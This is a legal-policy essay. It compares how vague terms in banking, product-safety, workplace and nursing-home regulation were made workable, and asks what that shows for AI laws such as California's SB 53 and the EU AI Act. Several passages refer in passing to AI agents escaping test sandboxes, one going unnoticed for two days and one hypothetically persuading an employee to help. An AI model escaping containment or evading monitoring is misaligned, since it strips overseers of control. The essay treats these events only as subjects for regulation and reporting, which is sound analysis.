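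The real numbers are large. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large banks in 2018 and found that law enforcement typically followed up on about 4% of their reports. But banks have an interest in showing that the reports are wasteful, and a report can help without any follow-up if an investigator later finds it in a database. Police who can search such a database are also less helpless than the police in the example.

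In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce unnecessary work. They clarified that a payment is not suspicious merely because it is close to the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash, and that banks do not have to document each decision not to report.

A bank can also fail to report suspicious activity because it does not monitor its transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of the value of its transactions unmonitored for years. Its interpretation of "suspicious" made no difference to the transactions it never examined. Similarly, a developer that does not monitor its agents could have little to report, whatever "loss of control" means.

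### What carries over to AI

The financial regulators had far more firms or far more events to learn from than an AI regulator has.

| Loose term | Firms it applies to | How often somebody must apply it | What can reveal a bad interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment or good outcomes | Thousands | Daily | Complaints and supervisors' reviews |
| Risk weights from banks' models | Mostly large banks | For every loan | Defaults, and other banks' estimates |
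| Systemic importance | Four designated companies at most | Rarely | A financial crisis, or a court |
| Material information | Thousands of listed companies | With every disclosure | Share prices and lawsuits |
| Suspicious transactions | Thousands of banks and other firms | Millions of reports a year | Prosecutions, in a minority of cases |
| Loss of control of an AI model | About 5 to 15 under the EU's Code | Perhaps often in testing, but rarely with great harm | Logs, shutdown tests and outside investigators |

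The flood of reports that Takáts describes is a much smaller worry for AI because there are few firms. If 15 developers each reported 100 doubtful incidents a year, officials would receive 1,500 reports, or about four a day. They could read them all and call the company about any odd ones. The volume could become a problem if companies automated their reporting, or if the law covered every small deviation by every agent.

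The AI Office could also easily repeat the Basel Committee's comparison with AI developers. It could give every developer the same 20 invented incidents and ask which ones are losses of control, or give them the same test results and ask how dangerous the model is. Diver proposed much the same test for the precision of a rule. If one company's answers were consistently the most lenient, officials would know to read its framework first. However, the comparison would not reveal whether all the companies were wrong in the same direction.

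The Basel experience gives reason to doubt developers' own estimates of catastrophic risk. Banks disagreed considerably about the risk of borrowers that rarely default, even though they used a common formula and had years of records. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A developer that puts the chance of one at 1 in 100,000 per year may be sincere, but officials have little way to check the number, and the company benefits if it is low. That is a good reason to require minimum safeguards regardless of the developer's estimate, similar to the floor under banks' models. Choosing those safeguards would be harder than setting the floor, which bank regulators could base on an existing standard method.

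SB 53 borrows the word "material", and a court could use probability and magnitude to decide whether a catastrophic risk is material. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 5,000 people is an expected five deaths a year, which few people would call immaterial. But nobody can check the estimate behind this calculation against a share price. Investors can also tell a court what they would have paid for a share, while people disagree much more about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. American courts made "material" usable by deciding many disputes, most of them about money. Lawmakers cannot reasonably wait for a similar number of AI catastrophes, but regulators could learn from harmless escapes if companies had to report them.

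Having few firms also makes each one powerful. MetLife had the money to fight its regulator in court, as every leading AI developer does. The FSA worried about London losing business to New York, and an AI regulator is likely to hear that strict supervision will drive developers abroad. This pressure is harder to resist if officials depend on developers for most of what they know about the technology.

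Frequent contact with supervisors might help with this. The largest American banks have government examiners assigned to them full time, some of whom work in the banks' offices. Examiners can ask how a bank's staff interpret a term before anything goes wrong, and they don't have to wait for the bank to decide that an event is reportable. SB 53 has no similar provision. The EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models, but that is not the same as having examiners work in a company's offices.

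Even close supervision is not enough if the problems supervisors find go unfixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

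## What does product-safety regulation show?

American regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but no regulator has enough staff to do the same at every company that sells toasters, toys or cars. Product-safety law therefore depends on manufacturers to recognise a danger and report it, under terms such as "unreasonable risk" that are about as vague as any in AI law.

### Reporting before anyone is certain

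Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission "immediately" if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must also report a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and finding* (2023), a defect is such a hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public because of the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products, the severity of the risk "or otherwise".

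The Commission has published an interpretive rule on these terms, which relies on examples more than thresholds. A knife can cut its owner, but its sharpness is not a defect, because a blunt knife would be useless. A kite made of material that conducts electricity is defective because it can electrocute someone if it touches a power line. Even one dangerous product can be enough to require a report if the possible injury is serious. The rule is much stricter about time. A firm must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If it is unsure whether information is reportable, it should normally finish investigating within ten working days.

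According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), firms in doubt should not delay a report until they are certain. The report may expressly deny that the product is dangerous, so a firm can report without conceding that it is.

Aroma, a Californian distributor of kitchen appliances, sold between 30,000 and 40,000 juice extractors, and 23 customers complained that theirs had failed, some by exploding. One woman suffered permanent damage to her hand and arm. Aroma tested the juicers, could not reproduce the fault, and told the Commission nothing until the Commission asked. In the 2004 appeal, reproduced in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Mirama Enterprises, Inc*, Aroma no longer disputed that it should have reported, but argued that it owed no penalty unless the government proved that the juicers were defective. The court disagreed, because information about a possible defect triggers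 the duty to report, and the report allows the Commission to find out whether the defect exists. Aroma could have included its test results in a report, but they were not a good reason to withhold one.

A duty like section 15(b) avoids the circularity that Arnold and Llerena found in the state AI laws, where officials may need the details of an incident to know whether the developer had to report it. It would also change the result in the sandbox case. The company would very probably have to report the escape, even though it was harmless, because it is information about what the next escape might do.

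The court also counted a violation for every juicer that Aroma had sold, because the statute makes failure to report a separate offence "with respect to each consumer product involved". Aroma thought it had committed 23 violations at most, one for each complaint. At $6,000 per violation, it would have reached the legal maximum of $1.5 million after 250 juicers. It paid $300,000, or no more than $10 per juicer. SB 53 has no similar instruction on how to count violations.

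Failing to report can also be a crime. The Chinese manufacturer Gree sold dehumidifiers in the United States that could overheat and catch fire. Prosecutors said two executives of its American sales companies, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, knew about the problem by September 2012, but the companies kept selling the machines for about six months before reporting it. Gree paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016 and agreed to pay $91 million in a criminal settlement in 2021. A jury convicted Chu and Loh in 2023, and in 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison.

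They were the first individuals convicted of this crime, about fifty years after Congress passed the act. A loosely worded reporting duty can evidently support a prison sentence, but it seems to do so only when the facts are clear, as they were with dehumidifiers that caught fire. Prosecutors had to prove that the two men broke the law knowingly and wilfully, which would be hard if they had honestly misjudged a borderline risk. SB 53 has only civil penalties, so an AI executive who hides an incident does not face prison under it.

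### When losing control is an unreasonable risk

Cars have their own law, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. A manufacturer must notify owners of any defect that relates to safety, which the act defines as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the act, declined in its early years to define a safety-related defect by rule, so judges had to interpret the term.

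The first appeal was about wheels that broke on GM pickup trucks. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks and wanted to count only wheels that failed within the weight limits in its manual. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) rejected both definitions. A part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, and normal operation includes any misuse the manufacturer could foresee. Some overloading was foreseeable, since GM's lawyer had admitted that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", but a wheel that collapses under four times its specified load is not defective.

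Both sides accepted that a collapsing wheel was an unreasonable risk, so the court didn't have to define that term. It did say that Congress had included the word "unreasonable" to require a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost. Under its ruling, the government has to show a significant number of failures, and it had collected affidavits from 160 owners reporting 436 of them. The manufacturer then has to prove that the owners had abused their trucks in ways nobody could have foreseen. If AI law had this rule, a developer that blamed a user's instructions for an agent's behaviour would have to prove that it could not have expected such instructions.

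Two years later, in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the same court had to decide what made a risk unreasonable. The pitman arm, a part that links the steering wheel to the front wheels, kept breaking in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM replied that the arms broke only when drivers were parking or turning slowly. Its expert calculated that the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would probably cause two more injuries, with less than a 1% chance of a death. The trial judge accepted this, but the D.C. Circuit reversed him in a few sentences. For the court, it was enough that GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these models as for those of adjacent years, that some arms had broken while people were driving, and that a driver loses control of the car when the arm breaks.

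Judge Harold Leventhal, who dissented in part, would have let GM argue that the breakages were harmless, but only with good data. GM had known early on that the arms were failing unusually often and could have asked its dealers what happened to the drivers, but it relied on a lack of complaints instead. He added that if the cars had been new, he would have ordered GM to warn their owners "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". A regulator could likewise ask for good data to support an AI developer's estimate that its agents are safe. The estimate deserves little weight if the company never investigated its agents' earlier escapes.

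Courts later extended the steering case into a general presumption. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised it as the rule that any defect involving a "loss of control" presumptively presents an unreasonable risk of accidents. SB 53 uses the same phrase but adds an injury condition, whereas courts treated losing control of a car as dangerous enough without one.

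The presumption is easy to apply to a Cadillac because everyone agrees on what steering is. It would be harder to apply to an AI agent that is running unmonitored, even though anyone could switch it off. Courts were also slow. The agency began investigating the Cadillacs in 1972, and the appeal court ruled in 1977, when the newest cars were about 17 years old. Still, it took only a few disputes over wheels and steering to give the act's "pivotal term" more specific content, as the D.C. Circuit recognized in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988).

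### The switch that GM called an inconvenience

None of this case law helped when GM's engineers failed to recognise a safety problem. In the early 2000s GM fitted several small cars, including the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When that happened, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags stopped working.

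GM asked Anton Valukas, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, to find out why it had taken about a decade to recall the cars. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told a US Senate subcommittee that GM's engineers knew about the stalls but did not consider them a safety issue. They reasoned that a driver could still control a stalled car and steer it to the side of the road, according to his report as quoted in a letter from the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know about the airbags. According to GM Authority (2014), a news site that covers the company, the report found that GM staff saw the switch as a matter of "customer convenience".

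The engineers were factually wrong about the airbags, but they also made a doubtful judgement about stalling, on which a court had already disagreed with GM. In *United States v. General Motors (Defective Quadrajet Carburetors)* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered a faulty part that could make a car stall. The driver then had to abandon the car in traffic or try to reach the side of the road, and the judge considered both dangerous. She added that nobody had to prove that a collision had happened or would happen. The appeal court agreed that the part was a safety defect but emphasised engine fires, so the ruling on stalling was less firm than the presumption about steering. It was still a clear warning, though GM's engineers may not have known about it.

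The label affected what GM did at almost every stage. In October 2004 an employee filed an internal report that the key might turn while someone was driving. A GM chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) shows that the company closed it without action because the part "met requirements". In fact, a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification.

In February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice that the engine could stall. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, notes that GM sent no notice to customers, although dealers were supposed to advise them to take unnecessary items off their key rings. In March engineers presented two "Best Solutions" to a committee, but neither improved the switch itself. GM's committees spent months debating whether any repair was worth its cost. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell'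 began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that cost would have been "immaterial" if GM had categorised the problem properly.

In December 2005 GM sent a bulletin about the switch to dealers and to NHTSA. A draft had included the word "stall", but the final version did not. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that GM generally kept this "hot" word out of its bulletins because it might suggest that the car needed a recall.

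In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number, so for years investigators could not see why cars from 2008 onwards had so many fewer accidents of this kind. In 2007 GM staff began to notice that airbags in Cobalts were not deploying. They did not connect this with the switch, although people outside the company did so that year. At a hearing in June 2014, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the subcommittee's chairman said that GM discovered in 2009 that the airbags depended on the position of the key. It took another four years to trace the fault to the switch. The discovery came from a lawsuit by the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt, when the family's investigator took two switches apart and compared them.

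GM waited ten more months before announcing the first recall, in February 2014. By late March the recall covered 2,190,934 cars in the United States. GM at first linked the defect to 13 deaths, but its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

The label mattered because the Safety Act requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding "in good faith" that a defect relates to safety. As long as engineers call a defect an inconvenience, nobody makes that decision and the five days do not begin. In 1983 a federal court tried to close this gap by holding that the duty also begins when a manufacturer should have made the decision. But that helps only if someone outside the company finds the defect, and NHTSA did not find the one in GM's ignition switches. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*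 (2014) describes opportunities the agency missed when it analyzed the data it had received.

In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted that it had not given notice in time and agreed to pay the maximum penalty of $35 million. At the statutory rate of $7,000 per car, the penalty would have exceeded $15 billion, but the legal cap reduced it to about $16 per car. In 2015 GM paid another $900 million to settle criminal charges, including one of concealing the defect from NHTSA.

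Valukas blamed much more than the label, including poor management and engineers who didn't understand how their own cars worked. One member of the House subcommittee complained that his report did not fully explain why GM had not treated stalling as a safety issue. It is also hard to call the engineers' decision minimal compliance, since they do not seem to have been looking for the least that the law allowed. They made an everyday technical classification, and the legal question never came up. The same could happen at an AI company if an engineer records an agent's escape as a bug in the test software. A lawyer who might have called it a loss of control would then never hear of it.

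The consent order was meant to prevent this. GM could no longer delay recall meetings on the ground that it had not yet found a defect's cause or a remedy. For a year, it had to send NHTSA a monthly list of every safety-related issue it was considering and report on new bulletins to dealers. It also had to work through hypothetical scenarios with officials to test whether its new procedures recognised a defect. GM's training material had encouraged staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and the company had to disavow such advice. With these measures, officials see more of the doubtful cases while a company is still deciding what to call them. The EU's AI Office could plausibly ask a developer for a similar list, though it would still omit any issue that nobody at the company considers safety-related.

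### A broad requirement and a plastic cylinder

For many products, the EU settles most doubtful cases before anything goes on sale. Since 1985 its legislators have set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to private standards bodies, mainly CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For example, the Toy Safety Directive of 2009 requires that small children cannot swallow or inhale a toy meant for them, or any part that comes off it. Under the matching standard, EN 71-1, a toy fails if it or a loose part fits inside a cylinder a little over 3 centimetres wide.

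The standard becomes "harmonised" when the European Commission, which requested it, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows it then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must treat the toy as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. The standard is voluntary, but a toymaker that uses another method must have an independent body examine the toy.

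In Diver's terms, the cylinder is transparent and accessible, and the broad requirement covers dangers that the cylinder misses. In the 2000s, children swallowed small, powerful magnets from toys. Two magnets could attract each other through the walls of the intestine and tear them. The standard did not yet cover this danger, but a toy that could cause such an injury was plainly unsafe under the directive. In 2008 the Commission required warnings on magnetic toys while the standards committee worked on a new test.

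Critics object that private committees end up making the law. Manufacturers send most of the members, because they have the expertise and can pay for the time, while consumer groups can afford to send very few. Until recently, people usually had to buy a standard to read it. The EU's Court of Justice has answered part of this criticism. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, so the court can interpret it. In 2024, it held that the public interest justified free access to four standards, most of them about toys.

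The objection matters more for AI than for toys. Engineers are well placed to measure a child's throat, but how much risk of losing control of a model the public should bear is a political question. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the AI Act would leave many choices about values to standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Standards bodies can also be slow. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, and the committee missed the deadline.

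For the most capable models, the Code of Practice stands in for a harmonised standard but has less legal force. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company may rely on the Code to show that it complies until a harmonised standard exists, but only following the standard would give it a presumption of conformity. A company that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

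The Code avoids some of the criticism, since independent experts led the drafting and anybody can read it free of charge. But it has no equivalent of the cylinder test, which a toymaker can use to find out whether its toy passes. A developer that follows the Code has a procedure, but it still has to choose its own risk tiers, so it is much less certain about the result.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

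British workplace safety law words its main duty loosely and requires employers to justify their conduct. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must ensure the safety of its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". It owes a similar duty to members of the public its work might endanger.

The classic interpretation of the phrase comes from a case older than the act, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when an unsupported part of a tunnel wall collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to support every tunnel in all its mines. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because some tunnels were much more dangerous than others. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk, before any accident, against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The law would excuse the owner for not averting the risk only if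 that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to it.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, and a better valve would reduce this to 1 in 10,000. The valve would save 0.018 lives a year on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £36,000 a year. A firm that simply compared cost with benefit would reject a valve that costs £100,000 a year. Under the *Edwards* test, the firm probably has to install it, since the cost is less than three times the benefit. If the valve cost £1 million a year, the firm could probably refuse. Courts have not fixed a ratio of cost to benefit, though British safety officials have used ratios of up to ten.

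The 1974 act also reverses the burden of proof. If prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer that never considered the risk will find this difficult. Under SB 53, by contrast, California must prove that a developer failed to follow its own framework, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

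The European Commission thought the British phrase was a loophole, because a 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure safety "in every aspect related to the work", with no exception for what is impracticable. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's complaint in 2007 (*Commission v. United Kingdom*, C-127/05). It did not accept that the directive made employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and it held that the Commission had not shown that the British phrase gave workers less protection than the directive required.

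The phrase has a reasonably good record. Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain in 1974 and 124 workers in the year to March 2025. Much of the fall must come from the disappearance of mines and heavy industry, so the wording explains at most part of it. The duty was also enforced by inspectors who could stop dangerous work, and employers could ignore official codes of practice only if they proved that they had complied in another way.

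In 2011 a government review by Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management, found that businesses often did more than the regulations required, partly because they misunderstood them. He did not blame the phrase itself and recommended keeping it.

A bigger difficulty for AI is that the *Edwards* calculation requires a probability. A coal company knew how often tunnels collapsed, but an AI developer may have no comparable data, and if it puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it can justify doing almost nothing. Reversing the burden of proof helps a little, because the developer would have to defend that number in court, as Leventhal wanted GM to defend its prediction about the Cadillacs. But if nobody has good data, the outcome will depend heavily on who bears that burden.

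### How much of this AI law has

Product-safety regulators often learn about a danger from someone other than the manufacturer. Aroma's customers wrote to the Commission, GM's spare-part sales revealed the broken steering arms, and a dead woman's family paid for the investigator who compared the switches. An agent that escapes from a test may leave no customer to complain or broken part to examine. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but a victim with weaker security might not have. AI regulators therefore need a broad reporting duty more than product regulators do, but California's reporting duty for AI is narrower than the one for products.

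The reporting duties in New York and Illinois are somewhat closer to section 15(b), because they begin with a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. Section 15(b) also covers doubts about whether a known fault could injure anybody in future.

The EU has more of the features that made loose terms workable for products. It has a code that explains the broad duty, and it places part of the burden of proof on companies that choose not to follow the code. It does not yet have a harmonised standard for the most capable models. A single test for loss of control may never exist, but narrower tests are possible. For example, a standards body could specify a test of whether an agent in a sandbox can reach an outside address, as simple as the toy tests in EN 71-1. A developer that passed would be presumed to have adequate network controls, and the broad duty would still cover an agent that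 got out by persuading an employee to help.

A legislature could also adopt the British burden of proof without defining "loss of control". If a model acted outside its limits and put people at risk, the developer would have to prove that better containment was not reasonably practicable. A court would then spend less time deciding whether a two-day escape counted as a loss of control and more time examining why it went unnoticed for so long.

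## Can regulators and courts make the terms more exact, and what limits them?

British judges worked out the meaning of "reasonably practicable" case by case over decades. People who defend vague AI terms expect officials to do something similar but faster, by applying "loss of control" or "serious incident" to events the drafters did not foresee. Officials must then learn of these events, have the power to interpret the terms, and be able to defend their interpretations in court.

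### What the European Commission can do

The Commission can make the AI Act's terms more exact by publishing guidelines on how it interprets them. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but EU judges hold the Commission to them unless it has a good reason to depart from them, so companies can rely on them to some extent. The AI Office can organise a revision of the Code of Practice, and the Commission can give the Code general validity throughout the EU. The Commission can also change the threshold of 10^25 computing operations by itself, but only the EU's legislators can amend the definitions of "systemic risk" and "serious incident" in Article 3.

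The European Commission's powers to investigate and fine companies date only from 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Before requesting information from a company, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with it, according to *Article 91*, the Commission's official page on that power.

So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Two days before the new powers began, the Commission opened a complaints channel, described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Only companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model can use it, so a company whose servers an agent has broken into cannot complain there unless it also builds on the model.

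The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the requests went to all the main AI companies and asked about their safety measures, use of outside testers and monitoring of released models. Every company answered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews article, instead links the requests to the summer's incidents. It says OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

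Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. But the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern", another loose phrase that no court has interpreted.

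On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. She said the Commission could also open investigations. By early December, there was no public sign that it had opened one or fined anyone for breaching these duties.

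These steps give the claim about adaptation only limited support. The AI Office responded within weeks to events that nobody had planned for, but it used a power to ask questions, which didn't require it to decide first whether an escape was a "serious incident". The loose definition therefore made little difference to its response. The office has still not told companies which escapes they must report.

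The Commission's guidance can also come late. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to obey the ban for at least five weeks before they can read the final guidelines.

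### What California's officials can do

California's Attorney General can investigate and sue a developer, and a court may then interpret SB 53. He can also give legislators and state officials formal opinions on legal questions. If a legislator asked him what "loss of control" means, judges would give his answer some weight, but it would not bind them.

The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but has little control over what companies must report. It cannot redefine "critical safety incident", although it can adopt regulations that accept a federal reporting scheme in place of California's. It could use its reporting form to ask companies to describe harmless escapes, but it could not require them to do so, because California law forbids agencies to enforce general rules that they have not formally adopted.

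The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern only which models and developers the act should cover. When legislators amended the bill, they replaced a rule-making power with these recommendations. That power was just as narrow, so it would not have clarified "loss of control" either.

The same amendments weakened the state's checks on how companies interpret their duties. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's final votes, reports that legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also made the risk assessments for models used inside a company confidential, so only the Office of Emergency Services sees summaries.

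California responded to the Hugging Face attack by suing under older laws on nuisance and unfair competition. The vague wording of those laws let the state adapt, but judges have been interpreting it for decades. SB 53 has no such history, and judges may not get many chances to build one because so few incidents meet its thresholds.

### Auditors as interpreters

Outside auditors can also interpret a developer's promises before anybody sues. Illinois SB 315, unlike SB 53, requires outside audits of large developers. An Illinois auditor could therefore be the first outsider required to decide whether a company's "appropriate measures to preserve human oversight" were appropriate.

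The 2025 versions of two California bills take other approaches. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies that set safety standards and certify developers against them. Certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. It would regulate who may audit and how independent they must be, but would leave auditors to decide what a loose term means.

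Certifiers under SB 813 would have more influence over the terms than auditors in Illinois, because they would write the standard as well as apply it. This is also the bill's main weakness, because if developers can choose among several certifiers, one that defines "loss of control" narrowly may win more customers. The state could withdraw its approval of that certifier, but only if it had staff who could recognise a weak definition. Illinois auditors face the problem that Gallagher raised about undemanding frameworks. In both cases, the developer presumably pays the certifier or auditor, and courts can still disagree with how they read the terms.

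### Nursing-home inspectors who agreed

Some officials have applied vague standards very consistently. John Braithwaite, Valerie Braithwaite and other colleagues compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States. In the late 1980s Australia introduced 31 broad standards, which required homes, for example, to respect residents' privacy and dignity and to feel "homelike". American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules, and many states added their own.

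When independent raters assessed the same Australian homes as the government's inspectors, they mostly reached the same conclusions, although American experts had expected the Australian standards to produce arbitrary ratings. American inspectors agreed much less.

One reason is that inspectors don't have time to check hundreds of rules. Suppose that two inspectors each check 100 of 500 rules, chosen at random. On average they will have only 20 rules in common, so their reports will differ even if both apply every rule perfectly. Inspectors with 31 standards can check them all. In practice, the American inspectors concentrated on the rules they knew or cared about, which varied from person to person.

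The Australian inspectors also worked in ways that helped them agree on ratings. They visited in small teams, talked to residents and staff, and discussed each rating before settling it. Many were nurses, and they saw enough homes to develop a common idea of what "homelike" meant. The short list of standards left them time for these conversations. Without the teams and the visits, vague wording might well have produced the arbitrary ratings the Americans predicted.

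Braithwaite later turned this into a more general theory. In a 2002 article, he argued that rules give more certainty when the regulated conduct is simple and stable and doesn't involve huge economic interests. He thought principles give more certainty when the conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, especially if regulators back them with non-binding rules and regularly discuss their meaning with firms.

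Frontier AI fits the second description closely, and the EU's combination of a broad act, a voluntary code and a structured dialogue resembles what he recommends. But AI officials don't yet have the practice that made the Australian inspectors reliable, which came from seeing the same kinds of problem in many homes. An AI Office official may see a serious escape a few times a year, and mostly through the documents a company chooses to send. Nobody has yet measured whether AI officials agree about what counts as a loss of control.

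### Fair notice and vague laws

American courts can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague. As the Ninth Circuit summarised in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a law can be too vague because it fails to give ordinary people a reasonable opportunity to understand what it prohibits, or because it encourages "arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

Business regulation usually passes this test. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and other smoking accessories sued before the village had enforced the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation because businesses can be expected to consult the law in advance and may be able to ask officials what it means. Courts are also more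 tolerant when the penalties are civil, and requiring that the offender acted knowingly can make a law's vagueness less of a problem. They are stricter when a law might interfere with free speech.

Most of this favours SB 53, which regulates a few wealthy companies and has only civil penalties. However, it has no procedure for developers to ask an official what "loss of control" means. It also requires them to publish their frameworks, which gives them a reason to argue that the stricter approach to speech applies.

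The March 2026 decision in *NetChoice* shows how a challenge might succeed. California had banned online businesses from using a child's personal information in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The state defended the phrase with clear cases, such as using the information to connect a child with an abuser. The court replied that the difficult cases were sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, and that the law gave no guidance on them. In Hart's terms, the state had pointed to the phrase's core, but the judges thought its penumbra was too large.

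The state also argued that "best interests of children" has an established meaning in family law. The court did not think this meaning carried over, because a family judge decides about one child after hearing the facts, whereas a business would have to decide in advance about every child who might use its service. A developer could use the same reasoning if California used the securities-law meaning of "material" to explain a "material" catastrophic risk.

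The requirement that a business know, or have reason to know, that it was harming a child did not save the law either, because it was unclear what the business had to know. A developer might face the same problem if it knows exactly what its agent did but not whether that counts as a loss of control.

Even so, a challenge to SB 53's loss-of-control category would probably fail. The category applies only if somebody dies or is injured, so it is much narrower than harm to a child's "well-being". The deception category is more vulnerable to a challenge, because it depends on a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and doesn't require any harm. The act defines catastrophic risk with numbers, though, and the provisions that the Ninth Circuit blocked had no numerical definitions. That ruling was also preliminary, since the court decided only that NetChoice was likely to win.

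A regulator can also violate fair notice by applying a new policy to past conduct. Before 2004, the Federal Communications Commission's policy did not clearly cover brief swearing or brief nudity in broadcasts. The agency tightened the policy that year and then used the new version to condemn broadcasters for earlier programmes. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set those decisions aside but left the agency free to apply a clear policy in future.

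Vague terms let regulators adapt enforcement only to a limited extent. A regulator that discovers a new kind of dangerous event can usually announce that a loose term covers it from now on. It will find it harder to punish the company whose agent revealed the problem, especially if officials had previously said that such events were not reportable. California said the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. If the next Attorney General reads the deception category more broadly, OpenAI could cite the state's earlier position.

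### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI has already tested the vagueness argument against a California AI law. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) confirms that vagueness was one of its arguments, alongside the claim that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech.

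According to the news site PPC Land (2026), xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". It also argued that a company cannot tell when it has disclosed enough, because the law's list of at least 12 topics is not exhaustive. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, noting that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He added that a list can give fair warning even if it is incomplete.

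The judge did recognise one open question: whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from someone else. He saw no need to answer it because xAI had not claimed to operate any such systems. His reasoning suggests that a developer cannot easily defeat a loose term by listing hard cases it has never faced.

xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that a Ninth Circuit panel appeared sceptical of the company at a hearing on 18 November. The judges mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Those decisions probably matter more to xAI's argument about speech than to its argument about vagueness.

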